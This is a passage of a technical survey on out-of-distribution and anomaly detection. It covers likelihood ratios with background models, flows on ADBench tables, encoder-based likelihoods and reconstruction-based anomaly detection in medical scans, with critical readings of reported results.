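Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that every background model is a stand-in for the distribution of outliers, the q(x) of the pipeline case. Bishop's density threshold assumes outliers are uniform, Ren and colleagues' method assumes they look like mutated inputs, and Serrà and colleagues' score assumes they are more likely the better they compress. Zhang and Wischik intend this as a defence of the ratio, which is the best possible score if the stand-in is right. But it also raises the objection that choosing a background model means choosing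 which outliers to expect.

We can make the objection precise. If unfamiliar inputs follow a distribution Q, their average score is

E_Q[log p(x) − log p_bg(x)] = KL(Q ‖ p_bg) − KL(Q ‖ p).

The entropy of Q cancels, as the entropic account of the paradox predicts. The remainder is negative only if the outliers are closer to the background model than to the main model. The background model doesn't have to match the outliers exactly, but it can fail on outliers far from both models.

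Ren and colleagues tuned their method on clothing images, using slightly mutated copies as simulated outliers. The settings they chose gave an AUROC of 0.958 on digits but only 0.414 on the letters of NotMNIST. Six of the nine settings they tried did worse than guessing on letters, and the best reached only 0.798, though it reached 0.996 on digits. The method's near-perfect result on digits is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on other outliers.

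Language models provide a clearer test. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used a general language model as the background model and a copy trained further on familiar texts as the main model. The familiar texts were newsgroup posts, and the outliers were sentences from film reviews. The likelihood from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008, because a text's likelihood falls with every word and the review sentences are much shorter than the posts. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods corrected for length and had an AUROC of 1.000.

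On spam text messages, however, the plain likelihood did better than the ratio, with an AUROC of 0.960 compared with 0.866. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages are unlikely under the background model as well, and subtracting its log-likelihood removes useful evidence. When the researchers trained the background model further on spam, the ratio's AUROC rose to 1.000. On the Enron emails, the ratio reached 0.991 even without examples of spam, compared with 0.721 for the likelihood.

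The objection is therefore largely correct, but it applies to the plain likelihood too. A background model improves on the plain likelihood if its assumption about outliers is more realistic than a uniform distribution. One option is to train it on a broad collection of real data, as *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020) does with general images. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the ratio doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone first has to discover the background statistics of the data.

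### Later work on DNA

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) returned to the bacteria benchmark with a larger classifier. The classifier was first trained to fill in missing letters in unlabelled DNA, including fragments from the tuning set. The Mahalanobis distance in this classifier had an AUROC of 0.775, slightly better than the likelihood ratio's 0.755. Adding ten labelled examples of each unknown genus to the training data raised the AUROC to about 0.86, but that figure is for genera the classifier had already seen.

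The score of 0.775 also depended on when training stopped. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that it was an early peak and that the AUROC later fell to 0.559. The fix is again to subtract a background term, here the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the classes together. This raised the AUROC at that later point from 0.559 to 0.720.

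Plain likelihood can be enough when the outliers are very different from the training data. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained mainly on DNA from wastewater. Its average loss per token (a short piece of sequence) was 1.24 on wastewater DNA, 5.22 on human DNA and 5.83 on random letters, so a simple threshold separated the wastewater DNA well from the other two. But the wastewater fragments came from the model's own training data, and human DNA is much easier to detect as an outlier than a new genus of bacteria.

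*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) used the uncertainty of classifiers trained on human sequences to distinguish human sequences from coronavirus sequences, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.89. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the human sequences, the classifiers flagged only 26% to 40% of the viral ones.

*Separating selection from mutation in antibody language models* (Matsen, Dumm and colleagues, 2026) used a similar correction to predict how mutations affect antibodies. A language model trained on antibodies gave almost 100 times lower probabilities to changes that require more than one DNA mutation, because these are rarer. The researchers built a separate model of how often each mutation occurs and trained their main model to learn only what natural selection adds. They fitted the mutation model to DNA that can't produce working antibodies and so escapes selection,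 which let them measure the background directly instead of simulating it with random mutations. For one antibody's heavy chain, the new model's predictions correlated at 0.69 with the measured effects of mutations on the amount of antibody that cells produced, compared with 0.15 for the language model.

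## Data tables and encoded images, 2025–2026: where plain likelihood works

Plain likelihood usually works on ordinary data tables, such as medical measurements or card payments, without the correction it needed to be useful on photographs and DNA. It also works much better on photographs if a trained network first turns each one into a short list of numbers describing its content.

### A flow on 47 tables

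Kim and colleagues tested plain likelihood on all 47 tables in ADBench, a public collection of anomaly detection tasks. Each row of a table is one input, such as a patient or a payment, labeled normal or anomalous. The researchers trained a normalizing flow on half of the normal rows, then tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They used Bishop's rule, treating rows with lower likelihood as more suspicious.

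The flow was NICE, an early design that changes volume by the same factor for every input. Its mean AUROC was 0.8575, compared with 0.8363 for DRL, the best of the 13 other detectors. Among all 14 methods, NICE had an average rank of 3.74 and DRL 5.04.

This lead is small, and it depends on how the researchers chose the settings. For each method, they used the single configuration with the highest mean AUROC on these same tables, and finding that configuration requires labelled anomalies. When they tuned each method separately for each table, the lead over DRL shrank from 0.021 to just under 0.010. A safer conclusion is that plain likelihood is about as good as the best specialized detectors.

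The training rows were also cleaner than they often are in practice. In a separate test on three tables, Kim and colleagues added anomalies to the training data, equal in number to 5% of the normal rows, and AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06.

Methods that help with photographs did not help here. The typicality test, which also flags unusually high likelihoods, lowered the mean AUROC to 0.8184. RealNVP, a more flexible flow, reached 0.8480.

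### What counts as a failure

Kim and colleagues also wanted to know how often likelihood fails on tables the way it does on house numbers. They argue that a low AUROC is not enough to show this, because some anomalies are hard for every method. By their definition, a "counterintuitive" failure occurs only if two conditions hold:

- More than a share β of the comparison detectors have a higher AUROC than the likelihood.
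- The smallest lead among those better detectors is greater than γ.

Glow clearly fails on CIFAR-10 and house numbers by this definition, since its AUROC was 6.4% and other detectors exceed 90%. None of the 47 tables met the definition's conditions for any β from 8/13 to 12/13 and any γ from 0.3 to 0.6.

These conditions for a failure are very strict. With γ at 0.3, a likelihood with an AUROC of 0.7 or more can't fail, because no detector can score above 1. The second condition can also exclude an obvious failure. Suppose the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.10, twelve detectors have 0.95 and one has 0.11. The smallest lead is then 0.01, so this doesn't count as a failure. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the check with the average lead and the largest lead, and the result was the same. The largest lead of any detector on any table was 0.166, which is better evidence than the result of applying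 the definition.

The flow came closest to failure on the "yeast" table, where its AUROC was 0.4652, meaning that an anomaly had a higher likelihood than a normal row about 53% of the time. This still doesn't meet the definition of failure, because only seven of the 13 detectors did better, one of them by just 0.0002. Eight of the 13 also scored below 0.5, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the task is hard in general.

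This verdict depends on which detectors are in the comparison. Five of them scored above 0.5 on yeast, each at least 0.078 higher than the flow. If the comparison included only these five and γ were 0.05, yeast would count as a failure. The detectors' poor results may also have a common cause. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that many methods that don't estimate a density still measure how isolated an input is. If the anomalies lie in the middle of the normal rows, these methods will fail for the same reason as the likelihood.

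The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on one of 47 tables and below 0.6 on five.

### Dimension and correlation

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and photographs partly to the number of dimensions. Suppose a row has d independent features, each with density p in normal rows and q in anomalous ones. For a perfect model, the average log-likelihood of normal rows minus that of anomalous rows is

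gap = d · (KL(q ‖ p) + H(q) − H(p)).

If the expression in brackets is negative, anomalous rows tend to get higher likelihoods than normal ones, and each added feature widens the gap. Chance variation in the log-likelihood grows only with √d, so this reversal also becomes more consistent. For example, suppose each feature follows a bell curve around 0, with variance 1 in normal rows and 0.25 in anomalous ones. The AUROC is then 0.30 with one feature, 0.10 with four and 0.02 with ten.

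However, extra dimensions magnify a difference in either direction, so they make detection easier if the expression is positive. Kim and colleagues saw both effects when they compressed images into approximately independent values and trained a flow on them. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, reducing 1,024 values to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.084 to 0.349, which made the reversal milder but didn't remove it. With the roles swapped, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862. The table with the most features, 1,555, showed no reversal, with an AUROC of 0.875. Low dimension can therefore explain why a reversal on a table would be mild, but not why reversals are so rare.

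The second part of the explanation is correlation. Flows trained on photographs use the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The columns of a table, such as age and blood pressure, usually predict each other less well, and there is little reason to expect a pattern learned from one table to hold for unrelated data.

Kim and colleagues compared how correlated the features were in different data sets by estimating each set's intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. Strongly correlated features leave fewer directions in which the data can vary. The estimate for CIFAR-10 was 11 out of 3,072 dimensions, or 0.4%. For two of the tables, the estimates were 70% and 81% of the total dimensions.

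The link to detection is less clear. Of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had an intrinsic dimension below half the number of features. This is hard to interpret without the same percentage for the other 19 tables.

The kind of anomaly may matter just as much, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They created four kinds of artificial anomaly from a table of satellite data:

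- rows with a wider spread around the normal groups,
- rows scattered evenly over a slightly larger range,
- groups of rows far from the normal ones,
- rows with normal values in each column that don't fit together.

The flow's AUROC was above 0.99 on all four. The reversal in the bell-curve example happened because the anomalies varied less than the normal data, and none of the anomalies here do. Plain likelihood may work on tables largely because real anomalies tend to be extreme or inconsistent rather than unusually simple. Kim and colleagues did not test tables with thousands of strongly correlated columns, such as gene measurements, which could behave more like photographs.

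### The likelihood of an encoded image

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a representation, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Ding and colleagues compute the likelihood of this list instead of the likelihood of the pixels. Their method has three steps:

1. A trained encoder, which stays fixed from then on, turns each familiar image into a representation z.
2. A diffusion model learns the distribution of these representations.
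3. For a new image, a program computes z and follows the diffusion model's deterministic path from z to pure noise.

The velocity along this path is

v = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇log p_t(z),

where f and g describe how training adds noise over time, and p_t is the density of the noisy representations at time t. The network estimates ∇log p_t, the direction in which this density rises fastest. Adding up the expansion of volume along the path then gives log p(z), just as it does for diffusion models of pixels. The lists are short, so this is cheap. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the model can score 1,500 representations per second.

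Ding and colleagues saw the reversal on images of house numbers when they used pixels, but not when they used representations from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

The main test used images from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as familiar inputs and images from four other collections as unfamiliar ones. It compared the likelihood with a nearest-neighbour score, the distance from an image's representation to the 50th closest one in the training set. The table shows the average AUROC over the four collections.

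| Encoder | Training task | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | Match different views of the same image | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | Similar to DINO, with far more images | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| ViT | Classify images | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-50d | Classify images | 0.832 | 0.897 |

For the first three encoders, which learned without class labels, the two scores differ by at most 0.03, while the best and worst encoders differ by almost 0.3. MAE and DINO have the same architecture, produce 768 numbers and learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so the main difference between them is the training task. MAE learned to fill in missing parts of an image, which requires details such as colour and texture, whereas DINO learned to match different views of an image, which works better if the encoder ignores many of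 those details.

With MAE, the likelihood paradox returned in one case. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.414, compared with 0.993 for DINOv2. Using representations is therefore not enough by itself, because density depends on the coordinates, and the encoder determines which differences between images count.

An average of 0.932 also leaves many errors. With DINOv2, a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images also accepts 32% of unfamiliar images. On the hardest of the four collections, it accepts 63%.

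### What the encoder has already learned

Ding and colleagues also tried to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue, after training the diffusion model only on images without tumours. The AUROC was 0.613 with DINO, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, and 0.894 with Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images. Nearest neighbours gave almost the same results, 0.608 and 0.884, so nearly all of the improvement came from the encoder.

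This changes how to interpret a good result. In Bishop's pipeline problem, the density model had to learn what made an input unusual from the familiar inputs alone. Here, much of that knowledge comes from the encoder, which often learned from a far larger dataset that may include things counted as unfamiliar in the test. For instance, another of the tissue encoders learned partly from a large archive of cancer samples. The ViT encoder was trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, so it may well have learned to recognize some of the "unfamiliar" objects.

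The experiments are good evidence that likelihood works once an encoder has separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They are weaker evidence about inputs unlike anything in the encoder's own training data, and those inputs may matter most for safety.

### When the density model is the weak part

A good encoder is not always enough. Järve and colleagues trained diffusion models on representations from ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier, and computed likelihoods in the same way. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers was 0.933. The table gives the averages for other comparisons, with near OOD images first and far OOD second.

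| Familiar images | Diffusion likelihood | Single bell curve | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.906 / 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.802 / 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 / 0.638 | 0.709 / 0.772 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

On ImageNet-200, the diffusion model did little better than guessing on near OOD images. Nearest neighbours worked well on the same representations, so the encoder was not the problem. Even a single bell curve, fitted in less than a minute, beat the diffusion model, which took almost 19 hours to train. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or that its training was unsuitable for 200 classes.

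They also tried scoring only the density of the noise at the end of the path, without the volume-expansion term. This raised the AUROC in four of the six comparisons, including both on ImageNet-200, where it was still lower than the bell curve's. In Ding and colleagues' tests with DINOv2, diffusion models that fitted the familiar representations better also detected unfamiliar images better, though this does not hold for every kind of feature model.

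### Larger encoders

A crude density model might be sufficient if the encoder separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs well enough. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil tested this on 59 combinations of encoder and task, without class labels, in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026).

One of their two detectors used the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of a single bell curve fitted to all familiar representations. The squared distance equals −2 log p(z) plus a constant, so the detector ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood under that bell curve would.

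The other detector used a diffusion model to compute a typicality score,

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / (−∇·s(z)),

where s is the gradient of the log-density. For a standard bell curve in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. This is about 1 for typical samples and 0 at the centre. The detector flags inputs whose score is rare among familiar inputs, so it can flag a point of very high density too.

With ImageNet-200 as the familiar set and two collections of near OOD images, the average AUROCs for three sizes of the DINOv3 encoder were:

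| Encoder size | Mahalanobis distance | Typicality score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 |

As the encoder grew, both detectors improved and the gap between them almost disappeared. Text representations from the Qwen3 language models showed a similar pattern. In a test that separated film reviews from other texts, detection with the typicality score improved from 0.764 with the smallest model to 0.949 with the largest, while detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved from 0.939 to 0.951. But the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.965 with BERT, a much older language model, so a larger encoder is not always better.

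### Differences that an encoder misses

Encoding helps little if the encoded data captures little of the difference between normal and anomalous inputs. Kim and colleagues also applied their flow to ten sets of encoded images and texts from ADBench. It beat six neural detectors on nine of them, but some of the winning scores were poor. The AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.584 on SVHN. In these image tasks, one class is normal and the others are anomalous, so the SVHN task is to tell one digit from the rest. An encoder trained on general photographs probably records little about which digit an image shows.

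On text, the flow scored 0.655 for newsgroup posts, 0.619 for Amazon reviews and 0.501 for film reviews. In the two review tasks, negative reviews are the anomalies. No neural detector scored above 0.54 on the film reviews. A general text encoder may represent a review's topic much more clearly than its opinion.

Kim and colleagues attribute the lack of reversals on encoded images to their higher intrinsic dimension, which was 23 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for SVHN, compared with 11 and 7 for the pixels. But 23 and 18 are close together, so they can't explain why detection worked so much better on CIFAR-10.

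Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, applied the same likelihood method to three encoders, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. The unfamiliar images included CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other damage. The AUROCs were:

| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
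| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

Each encoder was best at one task. Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's poor result on damaged images to training that makes its representations insensitive to such damage. This insensitivity may help a classifier that has to work with a dirty lens, but it hurts a detector that should report the dirt.

But the encoder is only part of the reason. Nearest neighbours on the same DINOv2 representations reached 0.867 on damaged images and 0.978 on house numbers, so the representations contained information that the likelihood did not capture. Nearest neighbours did better than the likelihood in seven of the nine combinations of encoder and task.

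House numbers were even harder to flag when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.642 with DINOv2 and 0.519 with ResNet-50. It still reached 0.903 with CLIP, but the combination reached only 0.806.

To combine the three encoders, Bhuyan converts each likelihood into a p-value, which is the share of held-out familiar images with a lower likelihood, and uses the smallest p-value. An image is therefore suspicious if its likelihood is unusually low with any one encoder. This also makes false alarms more likely. If the encoders are independent, a threshold of 0.05 for each would flag about 14% of familiar images, and keeping false alarms at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.017.

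Bhuyan also looked for a way to find an encoder's weaknesses without unfamiliar images. The test adds blur and noise to familiar images and measures how far their average log-likelihood falls. Across six models, two for each encoder, the size of this drop exactly predicted their ranking on damaged images. An operator can run such a test before using a detector, but it covers only the kinds of damage someone has thought to simulate.

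## Medical scans: judging an image by how well a model reconstructs it

A generative model can flag an unusual input without computing its probability. If a model trained only on normal brain scans reconstructs a scan that contains a tumour, it should put normal tissue where the tumour is. The reconstruction error, the difference between the original scan and the reconstruction, is then large in that region. A map of the error shows a radiologist where to look, and its mean or maximum over all pixels gives a score for the whole scan. As with the seizure detector of 1994, nobody has to collect examples of every disease first.

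### Rebuilding a scan with an autoencoder or a diffusion model

A plain autoencoder has an encoder f and a decoder g, like a variational autoencoder, but it gives each scan x a single short code instead of a distribution over codes. Training on normal scans minimizes the squared error ‖x − g(f(x))‖². The code is too short to store every detail, so the networks must rely on patterns that normal scans share.

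Suppose a scan has only two pixels, one from each side of the brain, and they are almost equally bright in every normal scan. An autoencoder that compresses each scan to one number can store their average and reconstruct both pixels with that value. A normal scan with brightnesses of 50 and 50 comes back unchanged. A scan of 20 and 80 also comes back as 50 and 50, with a squared error of 30² + 30² = 1,800, so the mismatch stands out. But a scan of 200 and 200 comes back unchanged, even if no training scan was nearly that bright. The autoencoder has learned that the two sides match, and it applies this rule even to inputs far from its training data.

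A variational autoencoder makes such copying harder by adding the penalty on unusual codes described earlier. Its images tend to be blurry because the reconstruction objective averages over several plausible images, as *Variational Autoencoders for Medical Image Segmentation* (Marzoug and Akhloufi, 2026) explains. The blur causes errors at every sharp edge, including the edges of healthy tissue.

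A diffusion model doesn't compress the scan. The usual procedure is:

1. Train the model to remove noise from normal scans.
2. Add noise to the new scan, enough to hide any abnormality.
3. Let the model remove the noise step by step, which fills in the hidden parts with normal anatomy.
4. Subtract the result from the original scan.

It is difficult to choose how much noise to add. If there is too little, the outline of a tumour remains and the model reconstructs it. Too much noise also erases the patient's own anatomy, so the model generates a healthy brain that differs from the scan almost everywhere.

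Some methods don't rely on a finished reconstruction. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026) looks for brain injuries caused by a lack of oxygen in newborns. It adds noise to the original scan at several levels separately, compares the denoising results at each level and adds up the differences. This located injuries substantially better than comparing the scan with a finished reconstruction, probably because faint signs of injury can fade during the many denoising steps.

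### Checking MRI scans before radiotherapy

Planning radiotherapy requires knowing how strongly each part of the body absorbs radiation, which a CT scan measures. Some hospitals now take only an MRI scan and use an AI program to generate a synthetic CT from it. In one case reported in *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues, 2026), a metal hip implant had wiped out a large area of a patient's MRI, and a clinically approved program filled the gap with soft tissue and left out the bone. The program isn't intended for patients with hip implants, but it processed the scan anyway. Other programs outline organs on the same images, so one bad scan can cause several errors.

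Kadhim and colleagues built a system to check scans before these programs use them. They trained it on normal pelvic scans from 384 prostate cancer patients, all from one scanner at Skåne University Hospital in Sweden.

The first stage is a variational autoencoder with a discrete code. It turns each slice of a scan into grids of tokens, each chosen from a fixed list. One grid records coarse anatomy and a second records the remaining detail. The second stage is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learns which tokens normally occur together by predicting hidden tokens in a grid from the rest.

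The system then examines a new scan in two ways:

- It hides tokens in a checkerboard pattern, lets the transformer replace them and decodes the result into a "healed" image. It compares this with the original using LPIPS, which measures how differently an image-recognition network responds to two images.
- It hides tokens at random and records the negative log-likelihood of each true token. A token with a predicted probability of 50% scores 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9.

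Healthy bladders and rectums vary a lot in how full they are, so large differences there are often harmless. The system therefore compares each pixel's difference with its mean and standard deviation in 15 normal patients who were not in the training set. Thresholds turn both results into maps of suspicious pixels. A slice's score is the total number of pixels marked on the two maps, and a patient's score is the sum over 12 central slices. The system flags the patient if that score exceeds a final threshold.

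For testing, the researchers took normal scans from 49 other patients and made 242 damaged copies with motion, noise, ghost images, blur or interference patterns. They also collected 36 real anomalies, including hip implants, radiotherapy applicators and scans with a cropped field of view. The AUROC was 0.97 for the artificial anomalies and 0.95 for the real ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the system detected 91.0% and 90.9% respectively.

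The false alarm rate is quite uncertain, because 5% of 49 patients is only two or three people. Two false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The researchers also chose the threshold using the test results, whereas a hospital would have to set it in advance. They stress that each site and scanner needs its own calibrated threshold.

The results on the real anomalies are also hard to interpret. In at least 24 of the 36 scans, including all the cropped ones and half of those with hip implants, the scanner settings differed from those in the training data. The system may have detected the settings rather than the implant, although a check on incoming scans should probably report unusual settings too. It missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a gel that doctors place between the prostate and the rectum to protect the rectum from radiation. Since those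 five are among the 36, it detected at most 31, or 86%, which doesn't match the reported 90.9%.

The two maps complement each other. The token scores were especially sensitive to hip implants, while the comparison with the healed image detected motion, noise and ghosting better. For brain scans, the researchers trained a separate version on public data from several scanners. Its AUROC was 0.81, even though they tested it on the slice in which each annotated abnormality looked largest.

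The system would send flagged scans to staff for review, along with a heatmap of the suspicious areas. Staff could then repeat the scan or order a real CT, for example. Kadhim and colleagues did not test whether high scores predict errors in synthetic CTs or organ outlines. They also did not test whether unflagged scans are safe to process automatically, so the system can't yet be used to certify scans.

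### Testing whether models learn normal brain anatomy

A detector can find the lesions in one test set without having learned much about healthy brains, for instance by marking everything unusually bright. *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) proposes three measures of what a model has learned about normal anatomy. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

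The restoration quality index (RQI) measures how well the model reproduces new healthy scans. It is the average of 1 − LPIPS/25, where 25 is a limit set above the LPIPS of the worst model in the study.

The anomaly to healthy index (AHI) tests whether rebuilt scans of sick patients look like healthy scans as a group. It uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the average and spread of their features in an image-recognition network:

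AHI = 1 − (FID_rebuilt − FID_healthy) / (FID_sick − FID_healthy).

Each FID is the distance from the healthy training scans, and "healthy" refers to new healthy scans. AHI is 1 if the rebuilt scans are as close to the training scans as new healthy scans are, and 0 if they are no closer than the sick patients' original scans.

The conservation and correction index (CACI) tests whether the model changes the lesion and leaves the rest alone. With S_H for the similarity between the original and rebuilt scan in healthy regions, and S_A for the similarity inside the lesion,

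CACI = 2 / (1/S_H + 1/(S_H − S_A)).

A model that copies everything might have S_H = S_A = 0.95, which gives a CACI of 0. A blurry model with S_H = 0.6 and S_A = 0.3 gets 0.40. A model that preserves healthy tissue and replaces the lesion, with S_H = 0.9 and S_A = 0.4, gets 0.64.

Bercea and colleagues trained 14 models on healthy brain scans and tested them on 171 abnormalities of 13 kinds. The plain autoencoder had a high RQI but a low AHI and CACI because it copied the lesions along with everything else. It detected only 25 of the 171 abnormalities. A variational autoencoder detected 90, and two basic diffusion models detected 114 and 133. AutoDDPM, a diffusion method that looks for suspicious regions and then rebuilds only those, detected 159.

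These counts are generous, since an abnormality counted as detected if the model marked at least 10% of the pixels in a box around it. AutoDDPM's average F1 score, which also penalizes marks on healthy tissue, was only 0.42.

To check the measures, 16 radiologists each rated 180 images for realism, quality and health without knowing which were real. Thirty of the images were real scans without visible disease, and the rest came from five of the models. The real scans scored only slightly higher on realism than the generated ones. The radiologists' ratings of realism and quality correlated very strongly with RQI, and their health ratings correlated somewhat less strongly with AHI. They saw each image on its own, so they couldn't judge whether a convincing healthy brain still resembled the patient's. The study therefore didn't test CACI, which is meant to measure that resemblance.

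Across all models, those with higher scores on the three measures tended to detect anomalies better, partly because both CACI and the detection scores reward changes inside the annotated lesion and penalize changes outside it. Among the five weakest models, those with higher restoration quality (RQI) tended to detect anomalies less well, which would be expected if they were mainly getting better at copying the input. RQI is therefore misleading on its own. *Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection*, a 2026 paper on a newer diffusion detector, also reports all three measures.

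AutoDDPM's success did not carry over to other scans. *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior* (Roy, Dorent and Burgos, 2026) compared several detectors, using the same network design for all the diffusion methods. The table shows each method's Dice score at the threshold that gave the highest score. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the marked and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes.

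| Method | Large brain tumours (MRI) | Simulated Alzheimer's disease (PET) |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.563 | 0.619 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.686 | 0.473 |
| IterMask² | 0.787 | 0.401 |
| AnoDDPM (diffusion, pixel-by-pixel noise) | 0.367 | 0.252 |
| AnoDDPM (diffusion, smoother noise) | 0.631 | 0.409 |
| AutoDDPM (diffusion) | 0.447 | 0.098 |
| Roy and colleagues' method (diffusion) | 0.723 | 0.657 |

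AutoDDPM was the worst method on the PET scans, where a variational autoencoder beat all the earlier diffusion methods. IterMask², which learns partly from artificial anomalies, was the best on tumours but did poorly on PET. A more powerful generative model therefore does not guarantee better detection, and a method's rank on one disease is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

Roy and colleagues treat the problem as one of inference. They assume that a hidden healthy image x₀ and a mask m produced the scan y. Where m is close to 1, the scan must agree with the healthy image, and where it is close to 0, they may differ. The program starts with an estimate of both and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce

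‖x₀ − x̂₀‖² + ‖m · (y − x₀)‖²,

plus terms that keep the mask smooth and stop it from falling to 0 everywhere. Here x̂₀ is the diffusion model's current proposal for a healthy brain. A tumour makes y − x₀ large, which pushes m down in that region and frees the model to fill it with healthy tissue. The final mask serves as the map of anomalies. When the researchers removed the mask, the program simply rebuilt the tumour, and the Dice score fell from 0.723 to 0.

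### Locating what made a liver model fail

Reconstruction can also help explain why another AI model failed. A program for outlining the liver on CT scans had worked well in most cases but failed on patients with metal stents or ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen), neither of which appeared in its training data. In *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, Woodland, Altaie and colleagues (2025) tested whether a generative model could locate such causes without having been trained on them. They used scans with ascites and scans with metal needles inserted to treat tumours.

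They used StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. Such networks offer no practical way to compute an image's likelihood, but they can reconstruct the image. The program searches for the generator input that produces the closest match to the scan, refining that input over 1,000 steps. The researchers avoided using an encoder because it can pass information about an anomaly into the reconstruction. StyleGAN2 was trained on about 137,000 slices without needles or ascites, and its reconstructions often replaced both with normal liver tissue.

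The researchers then divided each slice into square patches and looked for the one with the largest error. They measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which here compares the brightness values in two patches, ignoring where in the patch each value occurs. With patches covering a sixteenth of the image, the patch with the largest error contained the needle in 70% of cases and ascites in 93%. With patches a quarter as wide, the figures were 43% and 55%.

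The model was much worse at detecting whether a slice contained an anomaly, with an AUROC of 0.69 for needles and 0.67 for ascites. It could often locate a needle in a slice known to contain one, but it couldn't reliably pick out the slices with needles. Woodland and colleagues checked only whether a patch contained the anomaly, not whether the liver program had made its mistake there.

For scans of other body parts, averaging the squared error over the whole image gave an AUROC of 0.20 for brains and 0.15 for the head and neck, so the model usually rebuilt these unfamiliar slices with less error than ordinary abdomens. Counting only pixels inside the body raised both figures to 0.90. The original scores were probably low because a head takes up less of the image than an abdomen. Suppose the average error is 10 inside an abdomen that fills half the image, and 20 inside a head that fills a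 fifth of it. If the black background has no error, the average over the whole image is 5 for the abdomen and 4 for the head.

A second StyleGAN2, trained on chest X-rays, had similar trouble with images that contained no anatomy. Six of these 13 images were entirely black, and the model reconstructed them well.

### Why an easy foreign image can beat a normal one

Black images are easy to rebuild whether or not the training data included any. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, work out how much this matters for diffusion models. Let D_p be the best possible denoiser for the normal images and D_q the best possible one for some foreign images. A detector has only D_p. The average squared error of D_p on noisy foreign images splits into two parts, the error that even D_q would make and the squared difference between the two denoisers' answers. The gap between foreign and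 normal images is therefore

foreign error − normal error = (V_q − V_p) + E_q‖D_q(x_t) − D_p(x_t)‖².

V_q and V_p are the errors that remain when each denoiser works on its own kind of image, and x_t is a noisy foreign image. The expression in brackets is negative if foreign images are easier to denoise than normal ones. The last term measures the mismatch between the distributions and can't be negative. Foreign images get lower errors than normal ones whenever the expression in brackets is negative enough to outweigh the last term.

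We can check this with the two bell curves used earlier to explain the likelihood paradox. Both have mean 0, but normal values have variance 1 and foreign values have variance 0.25. After adding noise with variance 1, the best denoiser for normal values multiplies its input by 0.5 and has an average error of 0.5. The best denoiser for foreign values multiplies by 0.2 and has an average error of 0.2. Using the normal denoiser on foreign values adds a mismatch error of (0.5 − 0.2)² × 1.25 = 0.11, where 1.25 is the variance of a noisy foreign value. Its error on foreign values is therefore 0.2 + 0.11 = 0.31, well below its error of 0.5 on normal values.

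Both denoisers in the formula are already the best possible, so better training alone can't remove the problem. Javid and colleagues estimated the two terms for diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the foreign images. House numbers were so much easier to denoise that the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of their advantage, depending on the data set and noise level.

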